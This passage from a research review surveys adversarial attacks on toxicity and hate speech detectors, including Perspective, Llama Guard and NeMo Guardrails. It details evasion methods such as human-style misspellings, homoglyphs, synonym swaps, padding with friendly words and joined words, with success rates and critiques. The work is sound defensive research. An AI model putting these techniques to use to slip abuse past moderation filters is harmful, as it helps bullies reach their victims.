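Programs that swap and insert letters produce many spellings that nobody would write. Le and colleagues instead collected over 600,000 spellings from 18 million sentences that people posted or typed into a search engine. Their program, ANTHRO, groups words by sound. It extends Soundex, an old indexing system that drops vowels and turns consonants into digits, so that "Smith" and "Smyth" share the code S530. ANTHRO also treats "@" as "a" and "0" as "o", and it can require the first two letters to match. To attack a classifier, it looks up people's spellings of an important word, discards those that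 differ by more than one character, and tries the rest.

People are more inventive than the programs. They stretch words ("dirrrty"), hyphenate them ("de-pres-sion"), respell them by sound ("republikan"), and use capitals to add an insult ("democRATs"). Some of these changes are attempts to evade filters, but many are jokes, emphasis or typing errors.

To measure the difference, Le and colleagues used each attack to generate every altered spelling it could produce of more than 3,000 offensive words, then searched for those spellings in 34 million comments on news sites. They found 55.7% of ANTHRO's spellings, 7.1% of TextBugger's and 0.27% of DeepWordBug's. They also checked which spellings of five very common insults at least 50 Reddit users had written, and found 82.4% of ANTHRO's, 51.6% of TextBugger's and none of DeepWordBug's.

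A bully needs the victim to understand the insult, so an altered comment has to keep its meaning. Le and colleagues showed judges pairs of altered comments and asked which kept the meaning better and which looked more like human writing. The judges preferred ANTHRO's alterations on both counts. They took "stuupid" for a genuine typo more readily than "sutpid", and TextBugger sometimes destroyed the insult altogether, for instance by changing "dumb" to "dub".

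ANTHRO's realism did little to reduce its effectiveness. On toxic comments, it fooled the BERT classifier 72% of the time and the RoBERTa classifier 84% of the time, compared with 76% and 77% for TextBugger. An attack that could choose from both sets of spellings did better than either, fooling the classifiers 82% and 91% of the time. It remained effective when the researchers added a spelling corrector, partly because such correctors are designed for the kinds of errors that programs make.

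Le and colleagues also tested Perspective on 200 toxic comments. They report its precision, but a set that contains only toxic comments can't produce false positives, so the figures are presumably the share of comments that Perspective flagged. Replacing words at random with human spellings lowered this from 0.95 to 0.90 when a quarter of the comment was altered and to 0.82 when half was. The combined attack, which searches for the most damaging spellings, reduced it to 0.12. People who happen to misspell don't test each spelling in this way, so a detector's results on ordinary slang and typos, such as Samurai's on Formspring, don't show how well it would withstand such an attack.

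### Perspective after the first attacks

Perspective changed after 2017. Kahu and Ahuja (2025), in *All You Need is "Leet"*, resubmitted the altered phrases of Hosseini and colleagues and found that Perspective now gave them high toxicity scores. Kahu and Ahuja give no figures. Their paper cites nothing newer than 2019, so the test probably dates from that year. Google may have trained the model on such spellings or replaced it with a better one.

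Kahu and Ahuja took 20,705 tweets from a collection of hate speech. They used Perspective to find the most toxic words by removing one word at a time, then applied seven kinds of change. They tested the results on Perspective and on HateSonar, an open-source hate speech classifier. The table gives the results for four of the seven changes, as shares of all the tweets.

| Change | No longer "toxic" on Perspective | Same, plus tweets with no score | No longer "toxic" on HateSonar |
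|---|---|---|---|
| Letters swapped in the two most toxic words | 31.2% | 31.2% | 20.9% |
| Invisible spaces inside the most toxic word | 46.9% | 48.9% | 40.6% |
| Homoglyphs in three words | 57.2% | 73.2% | 47.7% |
| Homoglyphs, and underscores for all spaces | 79.8% | 86.8% | 68.2% |

The paper's headline figure of 86.8% includes tweets that Perspective did not score. For these, it returned a message that more training data was needed "to work in this language", presumably because the homoglyphs came from so many alphabets. Such tweets would count as evasions on a site that publishes unscored comments, but not on one that holds them for a moderator.

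The other figures also need care. A tweet counted as toxic if Perspective scored it 0.66 or higher, so some successful attacks left the score only slightly below that. The shares are also lower than a normal attack success rate because they include tweets that Perspective had not rated toxic before the attack. The only check on readability was a class presentation, where fellow students agreed that the examples were still hateful.

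Jigsaw treated misspellings as a weakness of fixed vocabularies. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe a model that reads raw bytes and learns how to group them. They tested it on comments with up to half the letters replaced, for instance "a" with "4", "@" or "/\\". Every model they tested got worse as they replaced more letters, but the new one performed better than the others at every level. Jigsaw launched it in December 2021 for ten additional languages and, for the time being, kept its existing models for the languages it already served, including English.

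Such changes make results from different years hard to compare. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw retrained Perspective without numbering the versions. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports that the average toxicity score of a well-known dataset from 2020 was 34% lower when it was rescored in February 2023. If an altered insult scores low today, part of the reason may therefore be a general drop in scores. To separate that drop from the effect of the alteration, a tester has to score the original and the altered text at the same time.

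A more recent test suggests that the attacks still work. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated a study from the year before that had used DeepWordBug, TextBugger and several other attacks on 120 hateful texts written by language models. The attacks succeeded against Perspective about as often as before, although Jigsaw had acknowledged the earlier results. Attacks that replace whole words succeeded most often.

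Becker and colleagues also found a flaw in how the original study tested OpenAI's moderation model. The study selected texts that scored at least 0.055 but counted an attack as successful if the score was below 0.37. Six of the 120 texts (5%) already met that criterion before anyone altered them. On a new sample chosen with consistent thresholds, attacks on OpenAI's model and another detector succeeded about six percentage points less often on average.

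Nobody will be able to repeat these tests on Perspective once it closes at the end of the year. Jigsaw stopped taking new requests for access after February 2026. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers will still be able to look up those scores, but they won't be able to get scores for new misspellings.

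## Attacks that replace words

If a filter blocks "idiot", a bully can write "dolt" instead. The new word is correctly spelled, so a spelling corrector leaves it alone, and detection depends on how abusive the classifier rates it. Suppose "dolt" has a weight of +0.5 in the toy classifier. Replacing "idiot" with "dolt" lowers the sum from 2 to −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 and the score from 0.88 to 0.38, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so the message isn't flagged. Samurai's correction stage would also leave "dolt" unchanged, so its rules would need to list the word as an abusive expression.

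Programs that automate such swaps can get past some toxicity classifiers more than 90% of the time. However, replacing a word, unlike misspelling it, can remove the insult. If the program replaces "idiot" with "genius", the toy score drops to 0.27, and the classifier is right not to flag the message. A success rate for word replacement therefore means little unless somebody has checked whether the altered texts are still toxic.

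### How TextFooler chooses a replacement

Researchers often compare new attacks with TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019). It is a black-box attack that works through a text as follows:

1. Rank the words by deleting each in turn, as in the search for misspellings. Skip function words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them would ruin the grammar.
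2. Look up the 50 words most similar to the top-ranked word in a table of embeddings.
3. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word.
4. Put each remaining candidate into the sentence. Discard it if a second model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, rates the new sentence as too different from the original.
5. If any remaining candidate changes the classifier's decision, use the one that keeps the sentence most similar, and stop. Otherwise, use the one that moves the score furthest and go on to the next word.

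An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words that appear in similar contexts have similar lists. TextFooler compares two lists by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Jin and colleagues required a cosine of at least 0.7 between a word and its replacement. They used embeddings that other researchers had adjusted to move synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart.

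In the toy classifier, "You are a stupid idiot" scores 0.98, and "idiot" again ranks first. Suppose the embeddings give "idiotic", "dolt" and "moron" as replacements. The part-of-speech filter removes "idiotic" because it is an adjective. With "dolt", the sum is −1 + 2 + 0.5 = 1.5 and the score is 0.82. With "moron", which has no weight, the score is 0.73. Neither score is under the threshold, so TextFooler keeps "moron", the lower-scoring word, and moves on to "stupid". Replacing "stupid" with "foolish", which also has no weight, lowers the score to 0.27. The resulting sentence, "You are a foolish moron", is about as insulting as the original.

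Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler on BERT classifiers trained for tasks such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones, not on toxic comments. On one-sentence reviews, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%, with about one word in six changed. On long reviews it fell from 90.9% to 13.6%, with only 6.1% of the words changed, but the attack needed an average of 1,134 queries per review. The ranking step caused much of the drop. When the researchers replaced the same share of words in the short reviews, but chose them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

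### Letting a language model suggest the words

TextFooler's table lists the same candidates for a word wherever it appears. A list that ignores context might include "broke" as a replacement for "poor" in "The restaurant service was poor". *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) uses this example to argue for candidates that suit the sentence. It gets them from BERT, a model trained to predict hidden words from the words around them. The attack hides an important word, takes BERT's top 50 predictions, and filters them by part of speech and sentence similarity.

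BERT guesses a hidden word only from the text around it, so its guesses fit the grammar and the topic but can differ in meaning from the original word. Garg and Ramakrishnan point out that for "the food was good", BERT may well suggest "bad". *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) therefore leaves the word visible while BERT suggests replacements. Its example is "I like the cat", where a model that can't see "cat" could just as easily suggest "dog". Leaving the words visible also lets BERT suggest replacements for all of them after processing the text only once. For attacks on sentiment classifiers, *BERT-ATTACK* also uses a dictionary to remove antonyms, because BERT doesn't separate them from synonyms.

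BERT-Attack needed fewer changes than TextFooler to do similar damage. On Yelp reviews, it cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 95.6% to 5.1% by changing 4.1% of the words, while TextFooler left accuracy at 6.6% and changed 12.8%. BAE was less effective than TextFooler when it could only replace words. On short film reviews, it left a BERT classifier with 44.1% accuracy, compared with 30.7% for TextFooler in the same test. BAE did better than TextFooler only when it could also insert new words.

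### Attacks built for toxicity classifiers

Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, adapted this kind of search into ToxicTrap, an attack on toxicity classifiers. Some of these classifiers give separate labels such as "insult", "threat" and "obscene", and merely changing the label from "insult" to "threat" would not help a bully. ToxicTrap therefore counts as successful only if the classifier assigns the text no toxic labels. In one example, changing "The village idiot" to "The village douche" lowered the toxicity score from 93% to under 0.1%.

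The paper's headline success rate of over 98% comes from attacks that could change characters as well as words. The researchers also ran the attack with word replacements alone, against a classifier for online comments and another for tweets. Both classifiers were versions of BERT that the researchers had trained themselves.

| Source of replacements | Success on comments | Success on tweets |
|---|---|---|
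| Synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database | 89.6% | 56.7% |
| 5 nearest words in the embeddings | 86.0% | 33.7% |
| 20 nearest words | 96.8% | 66.7% |
| 50 nearest words | 98.4% | 70.0% |
| BERT's 20 best guesses | 93.3% | 65.2% |

Lengthening the list of candidate replacements from 5 to 50 doubled the success rate on tweets. The extra candidates are less similar to the word they replace, so some of this gain may come from texts that have lost their original meaning.

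These rates only cover texts that the classifiers had caught before the attack. The comment classifier had caught about 60% of the toxic comments. If the attacker altered all of those using the 20 nearest words, the classifier would catch about 2% of all the toxic comments. The tweet classifier's rate would fall from 97% to about 32%. It may have resisted the attack better because more than 80% of its training tweets were offensive or hateful, which could have made it more likely to flag any tweet. The attack also had to change more of each tweet, 19% of the words on average. This is well above the stated limit of 10%, presumably because one word is more than a tenth of a short tweet.

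Bespalov and colleagues relied on automatic limits to preserve meaning, but their own examples show uneven results. For "America is white trash", BERT produced "utter trash", which is still abusive. WordNet produced "ashen trash", because "ashen" is a synonym for the colour white, and the list of 50 nearest words produced "pristine trash".

### TaeBench and the filtering of bad examples

Two of the same researchers later worked on separating good examples from bad ones. In *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) ran 20 variants of ToxicTrap and five older attacks, including TextFooler, TextBugger and DeepWordBug, against three classifiers of their own, producing 936,742 altered texts that fooled one of the classifiers. Some were good examples, such as "Because Sword is an knucklehead!", which kept the insult but replaced the word "imbecile". Others lost the insult, as when "We have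 incompetent idiots running Seattle" became "We have capable geeks running Seattle".

They removed duplicates, which made up almost half of the collection, and then texts with bad grammar or unnatural wording. Of the rest, they kept only the texts that two models both classified as toxic, which left 264,672. At each stage, people checked a random sample of 200 texts.

| Stage | Texts | Judged toxic by people | Judged natural by people |
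|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attacks | 936,742 | 88.5% | 79.6% |
| After the grammar and wording filters | 401,782 | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Final set | 264,672 | 94.2% | 86.0% |

The first row is the most direct evidence on whether altered insults remain insults. People judged about one in nine of the counted successes not toxic. With samples of 200, this share could easily be off by four percentage points. It may be higher for word replacements alone, because the sample also included misspellings. But people may not have found all of the original comments toxic either.

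The last filter was much stricter than the human judges. Going by the samples, roughly three quarters of the 137,110 texts it removed were still toxic. These were the abusive texts that are hard for models to recognise, so the final set is probably easier for detectors than the raw attacks were.

Even so, many of the texts got past detectors that the attacks had never been run against. Zhu and colleagues tried four: Detoxify, an open-source classifier; OpenAI's moderation service; Llama Guard, a language model from Meta that screens chatbot conversations; and NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from Nvidia that they ran with GPT-3.5. They also tested the detectors on harmless comments that they had altered to look toxic.

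| Detector | Abusive comments missed | Abusive tweets missed | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 36.2% | 36.1% | 81.3% |
| OpenAI moderation | 21.7% | 36.4% | 33.4% |
| Llama Guard | 77.2% | 67.4% | 3.5% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 8.9% | 7.3% | 60.3% |

NeMo Guardrails missed the fewest abusive texts, but it also flagged most of the harmless comments, as the last column shows. Llama Guard flagged few harmless comments but missed many abusive texts. The columns for abusive texts show miss rates, which include some texts that the detectors would have missed unaltered. However, Zhu and colleagues report that the detectors missed more of the altered comments than of the originals.

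All of these detectors are now at least two years old, but a newer study has similar results. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025) reports that adversarial changes can reduce the accuracy of toxicity classifiers based on BERT and RoBERTa to near zero. It also reports weaknesses in Llama Guard 2, and that the classifiers were more vulnerable on texts about some minority groups than on texts about others.

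### Do the altered texts mean the same?

Several groups of researchers argue that word replacement attacks have high success rates mostly because the replacements are poor. Morris and colleagues cite a film review that TextFooler changed from "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable". The classifier switched from negative to positive, and a human reader might well do the same.

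Jin and colleagues had checked their examples with people. Two judges per task gave altered short reviews the same label as the originals 92% of the time, and the average similarity rating was 0.91 out of 1. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which introduced an earlier attack that searches for synonyms with a genetic algorithm, also reports that people in a study classified the altered texts correctly and found them similar to the originals.

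Morris and colleagues suspected that the word "similar" was part of the reason, since two sentences that share nine words out of ten look similar even if the tenth reverses the meaning. They instead asked people whether they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and those of the genetic attack 2.70, both below the 4 that the researchers considered the minimum for a valid example.

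Researchers tightened TextFooler's rules, using human ratings to choose the new limits. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 between the old and new words and at least 0.98 between the sentences, plus a grammar check. The average rating rose to about 4, and the attack's success rate on short film reviews fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. The limit on word similarity caused most of this drop. Without it the success rate was 52.9%, while removing the grammar check made almost no difference.

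The 10.6% figure probably underestimates how often a valid attack exists, because a limit strict enough to exclude nearly all bad replacements also excludes many good ones. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, "contrived situations" became "engineered circumstances", which keeps the criticism even though the words are not close synonyms. The rate for valid attacks should therefore lie between 10.6% and 86.6%.

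In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) studied four word-replacement attacks on BERT and concluded that between 96% and 99% of the altered texts did not preserve the meaning. They had people rate individual replacements and combined the ratings in a probabilistic analysis. An approach like this can reject most texts with many replacements, even if each replacement is likely to preserve the meaning. For example, if each has an 80% chance of doing so and a text passes only if all of them do, about 11% of texts with ten replacements pass.

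### What readers make of them

An altered text shows that a classifier was wrong if it still deserves the original label, even if some of its meaning has changed. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, measured this with 378 participants and nine word-replacement attacks. The texts were film and business reviews of up to 50 words, and all of the altered ones had fooled a classifier. Participants said whether each review was positive or negative without seeing the other version. The table shows the results for four of the attacks, including PWWS, which takes its synonyms from WordNet.

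| Texts | Source of replacements | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | none | 88.8% |
| TextFooler | adjusted embeddings | 85.9% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT, word visible | 71.1% |
| BAE | BERT, word hidden | 55.4% |

Across all nine attacks, participants labelled 71.9% of the altered texts correctly, but accuracy varied widely between attacks. They labelled TextFooler's texts almost as accurately as the originals, and the difference was not statistically significant. Their accuracy on BAE's texts was little better than chance.

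Multiplying the counted success rate by the share of altered texts that people still label correctly gives a rough correction. This lowers TextFooler's rate on short film reviews from 87% to about 74%, and the rate for BAE with replacements only from 48% to about 27%. The correction is slightly too large, because people also disagreed with the labels of 11% of the original texts. If the toxicity share from TaeBench applied to ToxicTrap's word replacements, ToxicTrap's success rate on comments would fall from 96.8% to about 86%.

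Participants also suspected computer alteration in 60.3% of the altered texts, compared with 21.4% of the originals, and they found the altered texts less clear. This is a serious problem for someone who writes fake reviews, which have to look genuine, but it matters less to a bully.

### Why similarity scores miss antonyms

Attacks often produce texts whose meaning has changed because automatic checks can't reliably detect the change. Antonyms are especially hard for these checks because they appear in the same contexts. People write "the food was good" and "the food was bad" in the same kinds of reviews, so a model that learns from context treats "good" and "bad" as similar.

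The adjusted embeddings that TextFooler uses reduce this problem. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) examined lists of 30 candidate replacements for words in news texts. The lists from the adjusted embeddings contained no antonyms found in WordNet, while BERT's contained about one antonym per 11 to 17 lists. This fits the results of Dyrmishi and colleagues, in which the attacks that used BERT's suggestions did worse than TextFooler. But WordNet doesn't cover every replacement that reverses the meaning. It doesn't list "capable" as the opposite of "incompetent", or "just" as the opposite of "hardly", yet both replacements reversed a criticism.

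The sentence-similarity filter should catch such cases, but it compares whole sentences, so changing a single word has little effect on the score even when the meaning depends on that word. When Jin and colleagues switched the filter off, TextFooler's success rate on short film reviews only rose from 87% to 93%, so the filter had been stopping few attacks. Garg and Ramakrishnan found that texts in which BAE had both replaced and inserted words got higher similarity scores than texts with replacements only, but people found them less natural and were more likely to mislabel them.

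Words with several senses cause similar errors. WordNet lists "urge" as a synonym of "recommend", as in recommending that someone stay at home, but "I highly urge it" makes no sense in a film review. Chiang and Lee checked 26,600 replacements by PWWS and found that only 20% were synonyms in the right sense, while 75% belonged to a different sense of the word, which they treat as invalid. That is reasonable for an attack that is meant to use synonyms, but a bully can change "the village idiot" to "the village douche" and still insult someone, even though the two words are not synonyms.

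### How far the objection goes

The objection undermines many published success rates, particularly for attacks that use BERT to suggest replacement words. Success rates that no human has checked are also not a sound basis for comparing two attacks or two detectors. The objection matters less for toxicity classifiers. If about 89% of the counted successes are still toxic, most of the reported evasions are real.

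Even the corrected rates may understate the risk, because each bad example counts as a failed attack. A program stops at the first text that fools the classifier, and it can't detect that "capable geeks" is no longer an insult. A person would notice and try another word. Sometimes no other word would work, but a bad example doesn't show that the classifier would have withstood a better one.

The objection applies less to misspellings because they don't introduce a new word. Morris and colleagues say that misspellings preserve the meaning as long as readers can correct them, and readers usually can. In the TextBugger study, which mostly changed characters, people labelled the altered texts almost as accurately as the originals. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, accuracy was 17 percentage points lower on the altered texts.

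People notice misspellings easily, and spell checkers can often reverse them, so Dyrmishi and colleagues left character changes out of their study.

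## Attacks that change the text around the insult

A bully can also leave the insult as it is and change the rest of the message. "You are an idiot" might become "You are an idiot, love, friend" or "Youareanidiot". A spelling corrector has nothing to repair in the first version, and it can repair the second only if it can split joined words. Adding "not", by contrast, mostly leads detectors to flag harmless messages.

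### Diluting the insult

The toy classifier adds up the weights of all the words, so a friendly word with a negative weight can offset an abusive one. Suppose that "love" and "friend" each have a weight of −1.2 because they appear mostly in harmless messages. Adding one of them to "You are an idiot" lowers the sum from 2 to 0.8 and the score from 0.88 to 0.69. Adding both lowers the sum to −0.4 and the score to 0.40, below the threshold of 0.5, although the victim still reads the insult.

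Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, compare adding pleasant words to a hateful message with "good word attacks" on spam filters, in which spammers add words typical of legitimate email. They argue that classification is a poor fit for hate speech because a classifier labels a text by the kind of content that dominates it, while a hateful message stays hateful however many pleasant words surround it.

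Perspective had a cruder weakness of this kind. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it scored only the first 501 characters of a text, and its published documentation didn't mention the limit. An insult that came after 501 characters of small talk would therefore not have affected the score. A website could have avoided this by splitting long comments, but only if its operators knew about the limit.

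### Joining the words

The toy classifier treats "Youareanidiot" as a single unknown word, so it scores the message 0.27. Removing the spaces hides every word from any detector that looks up whole words.

A character-based detector instead looks for short runs of characters, for example all runs of one to five. "Idiot" is a run of five letters, so removing the spaces leaves it intact. The detector loses only the runs that contained a space, such as "n idi", and gains some meaningless ones, such as "anidi". Losing the word boundaries can matter, but most of the evidence for the insult remains.

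### Seven detectors from 2018

Gröndahl and colleagues rebuilt seven hate speech detectors from four earlier papers. Two were character-based and trained on personal attacks on Wikipedia. The other five were word-based and trained on tweets, and four of those were CNN+GRU or LSTM models, which are neural networks that process words in sequence.

The researchers altered the hateful texts in each detector's test set in six ways:

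- swapping two inner letters of a word;
- replacing letters with digits (leetspeak);
- splitting words with a space;
- removing all spaces;
- adding 10 to 50 common English words at the end;
- adding 10 to 50 words typical of the harmless training texts.

The researchers then combined removing spaces with adding a single word, "love". *Hate speech detecting AIs are fools for "love"*, a news release about the study from the Finnish research institute HIIT, gives the example of "I hate you" becoming "Ihateyou love". The added word makes the attack more reliable, because without it success depends on how the detector treats an unknown token.

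The table shows F1 scores for the hateful class. "Words added" refers to words from the harmless training texts, which usually lowered the scores slightly more than common English words did.

| Detector | Unaltered | Letters swapped | Leetspeak | Spaces added | Spaces removed | Words added | "Love" attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, characters | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
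| Multilayer perceptron, characters | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| CNN+GRU, hateful tweets | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| CNN+GRU, racist or sexist tweets | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| CNN+GRU, tweets against refugees and Muslims | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| LSTM, racist or sexist tweets | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
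| Logistic regression, words | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.00 |

Removing the spaces made every word-based detector useless. The character-based detectors did better, but they still missed much more than before. For example, if the first of these originally had precision and recall of 75%, a fall in F1 to 0.54 means it caught only about 46% of the hateful comments.

Gröndahl and colleagues concluded that character-based models were the most effective protection against their attacks. The way the detectors work explains this for removed spaces. For added words, the comparison is less fair, because the Wikipedia comments averaged 84 words and the tweets about 20, and thirty extra words dilute a tweet much more than a long comment. The researchers also didn't test how easily people could read the altered texts, although "Ihateyou love" is easy enough to read.

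### What extra training repaired

The researchers then retrained each detector on its original training texts plus an altered copy of each text, a simple form of adversarial training. This worked well against leetspeak, which always replaces a letter with the same digit. The F1 score of the CNN+GRU detector for racist or sexist tweets rose from 0.09 to 0.77. Retraining also made most detectors better at handling added words. The LSTM's score rose from 0.15 to 0.69, almost its original level. But the added words in training and testing came from the same source, so an attacker who chose other words might do better.

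The retraining did not help word-based detectors when the spaces were missing. Their scores stayed at 0.02 or below, because each joined comment is a new string that is unlikely to appear again. The character-based detectors recovered fully, to 0.75 and 0.76. Deleting all spaces before training and testing worked nearly as well for them and lowered F1 on ordinary text by at most 0.03.

Retraining lowered one model's score under attack from 0.45 to 0.30. The model, a word-based logistic regression, sorted tweets into hateful, offensive and neither. Added words had barely affected it before retraining, probably because ordinary words don't make a tweet look offensive.

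*Hate Speech Detection* (Pajola, 2018), a master's thesis on the same experiments, adds a small test of how accuracy relates to resistance to attack. Pajola trained classifiers made of 100 decision trees on the Wikipedia comments and varied the depth of the trees. Deeper trees were more accurate on ordinary comments but more vulnerable to added words. The added words did not affect the shallowest trees at all, but those trees were also the least accurate.

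### The "love" attack on Perspective

Gröndahl and colleagues also tried the nine phrases that Hosseini and colleagues had used against Perspective the year before. Unaltered, the phrases scored between 0.88 and 0.99. The misspelled versions now scored between 0.38 and 0.94, but the "love" attack worked, lowering the scores to between 0.15 and 0.37.

Pajola reports the scores for each change separately. When only the spaces were removed, six of the nine phrases scored exactly 0.51, probably the model's standard score for unknown strings, like the 34% in 2017. This change alone would have got only two of the nine phrases through at a threshold of 0.5, but all nine at 0.8, Coral's default. Adding common words without removing spaces was much less effective and left eight phrases at 0.70 or above.

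These results describe Perspective as it was in 2018, but they show that fixing one published attack had not fixed the next one.

### Later detectors

Language models such as BERT cope better with added words. Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2019), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, lengthened comments by repeating harmless parts of each comment at its end. A BERT classifier's recall fell from 91% to 88% on Wikipedia comments and from 72% to 65% on tweets. Changing characters in the toxic words lowered recall much more, to 61% and 31%. The dilution was mild, though, because Kurita and colleagues didn't pick words that the classifier associated with friendly text, as an attacker with access to its scores could.

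Missing spaces remained a problem for longer. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 3,728 short test statements, grouped by the ability they test. Perspective caught 80% of the hateful statements with a missing space, such as "Deathto all [group]", compared with 96% to 99% of plainly worded expressions of hatred or contempt. Two BERT detectors caught 68% and 51% of the statements with a missing space. The missing-space test is easier than the 2018 attack, which removed every space.

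In a bachelor's thesis, Wunderlin repeated the 2018 experiments with two German detectors. They did better than the 2018 detectors, but simple attacks still affected them strongly, and removing all spaces was among the most damaging.

The byte-based model that Jigsaw launched in 2021 should be less sensitive to missing spaces. At each position, it weighs blocks of one to four bytes, so a missing space directly affects only the blocks around it. But Lees and colleagues tested the model on replaced letters, not on joined words.

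### Negation

A detector can resist dilution by ignoring the friendly words and flagging any text that contains an abusive one. Gröndahl and colleagues suggest reconsidering keyword-based methods for this reason. But such a detector also flags harmless sentences such as "You are not an idiot".

Perspective made this mistake too, on the climate comment and others. Hosseini and colleagues inserted "not" into all nine of their phrases, and the scores stayed between 65% and 84%.

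A detector can't simply treat "not" as a sign of harmlessness, because people also use it to express hate. The HateCheck statements include both uses:

| Detector | Harmless, such as "No [group] deserves to die": correct | Hateful, such as "[group] lives do not matter": correct |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 3.8% | 96.4% |
| BERT, first version | 12.8% | 85.0% |
| BERT, second version | 12.0% | 60.7% |
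| SiftNinja | 96.2% | 2.9% |

Perspective flagged nearly all statements of both kinds. SiftNinja, another commercial detector, flagged almost none, so its 96.2% score would look impressive in a test of only harmless negations.

### A wrapper for "not"

Alexiou and Mertoguno tried to correct Perspective's error without changing the model. They put a wrapper around it, a program that processes the text before Perspective scores it and adjusts the scores afterwards. The simplest of their successful versions works as follows:

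1. Expand contractions, so that "aren't" becomes "are not".
2. Use a grammar tool to find the words that each "not" applies to, and split the text into negated and other segments.
3. Get a Perspective score for each segment.
4. If a negated segment scores above 0.5, replace its score s with 1 − s.
5. Average the segment scores, weighting each by its number of words.

In the climate comment that ends with "you are not an idiot", the segment "not an idiot" scores 0.93, which the wrapper turns into 0.07. The other segments score 0.12 or less, so the final score is about 0.1. Perspective alone gives the comment 0.80.

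To test the wrapper on more text, Alexiou and Mertoguno took toxic comments from two Jigsaw test sets and inserted "not" before the most toxic words, which they found with a profanity filter and Perspective itself. They counted all the resulting comments, 382 from one set and 418 from the other, as non-toxic. Perspective scored only 0.3% of them below 0.5. The wrapper version described above and another that estimates the weights by querying Perspective repeatedly got between 82% and 87% right. The paper dates from 2026, but it lists some web sources as last accessed in April 2022, so the tests may be several years old.

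A different approach, replacing negated words with their opposites, got at most 42% right. Many insults have no opposite, and the number of sentences to score can grow fivefold with each negated word.

### What the wrapper leaves uncovered

The gain is large, but the test can't show whether the program misses more toxic comments as a result. Every comment in the test counts as non-toxic, so a program that never flagged anything would score 100%. Some of the labels are also doubtful. In a comment about "scumbags" who should "rot", the procedure negated those two words, but according to the paper, many highly toxic words remained. Letting such a comment through counts as a success, though the comment may still be toxic.

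The toy classifier shows how the wrapper could create new misses. With the wrapper, "You are not an idiot" correctly scores 0.18. But if the wrapper applies "not" to the whole phrase, "You are not just an idiot" scores 0.17, even though a bully could follow it with something worse. Samurai's rules, which are meant to let "I don't think you are an idiot" through, would also have to distinguish "not just" from a denial.

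Splitting a text can also break up an insult that depends on negation. For example, "[group] lives do not matter" can be split into "[group] lives do" and "not matter", neither of which is abusive by itself. Perspective caught nearly all such statements when it scored them whole, but the wrapper would probably miss many of them.

Averaging also makes dilution easier. The toy classifier gives "I am not angry and not upset. You are an idiot" a score of 0.88, because none of the other words has a weight. With the wrapper, the first sentence (seven words) scores 0.27 and the second (four words) scores 0.88. The average, weighted by word count, is 0.49, so the insult gets through. An attacker who knows about the wrapper needs to add only a few harmless negations.

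The wrapper also depends on the classifier inside it. If Perspective can't recognise a misspelled insult, the wrapper has no high score to work with. Alexiou and Mertoguno also tried the wrapper on two classifiers of their own. Each missed four of the nine original insults from 2017, and a correction for negation can't recover those.

Many false alarms don't involve "not". In the HateCheck tests, Perspective correctly classified as non-hateful only 15.6% of statements that quoted hate speech to condemn it, and 18.4% of those that objected to it without quoting it. A statement like "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting" contains no negation, so the wrapper would leave its score unchanged.

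## Tests on cyberbullying detectors

The attacks in the previous sections targeted detectors of toxicity and hate speech. Samurai's makers sell it as a cyberbullying detector, a kind researchers have attacked much less often. When Juarez and colleagues published their study in October 2025, they knew of only one earlier test, from 2022. Both studies found that changing a few words or letters can get more bullying past a detector. But neither tested a commercial product or gave a reliable figure for how often a determined bully would succeed.

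### What makes these detectors different

Researchers have little cyberbullying data for training and testing. For the earlier test, *Cyberbullying Classifiers are Sensitive to Model-Agnostic Perturbations* (2022), Emmery, Kádár and colleagues merged five English collections from Ask.fm, MySpace, YouTube and Twitter, which gave them 5,350 bullying texts and about 80,000 others. Juarez and colleagues had 3,845 bullying tweets, but only 678 bullying threads from Instagram and 304 from the video app Vine. According to *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (2026), datasets that record who plays which role in a conversation are also small, and they represent young people poorly.

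Small datasets make the results uncertain. If an attack succeeds on 20 out of 200 Vine threads, the measured rate is 10%, but the true rate could easily be between 6% and 15%. Emmery and colleagues suggest that a detector trained on little data may also be easier to fool, presumably because its training data contains fewer ways of insulting someone.

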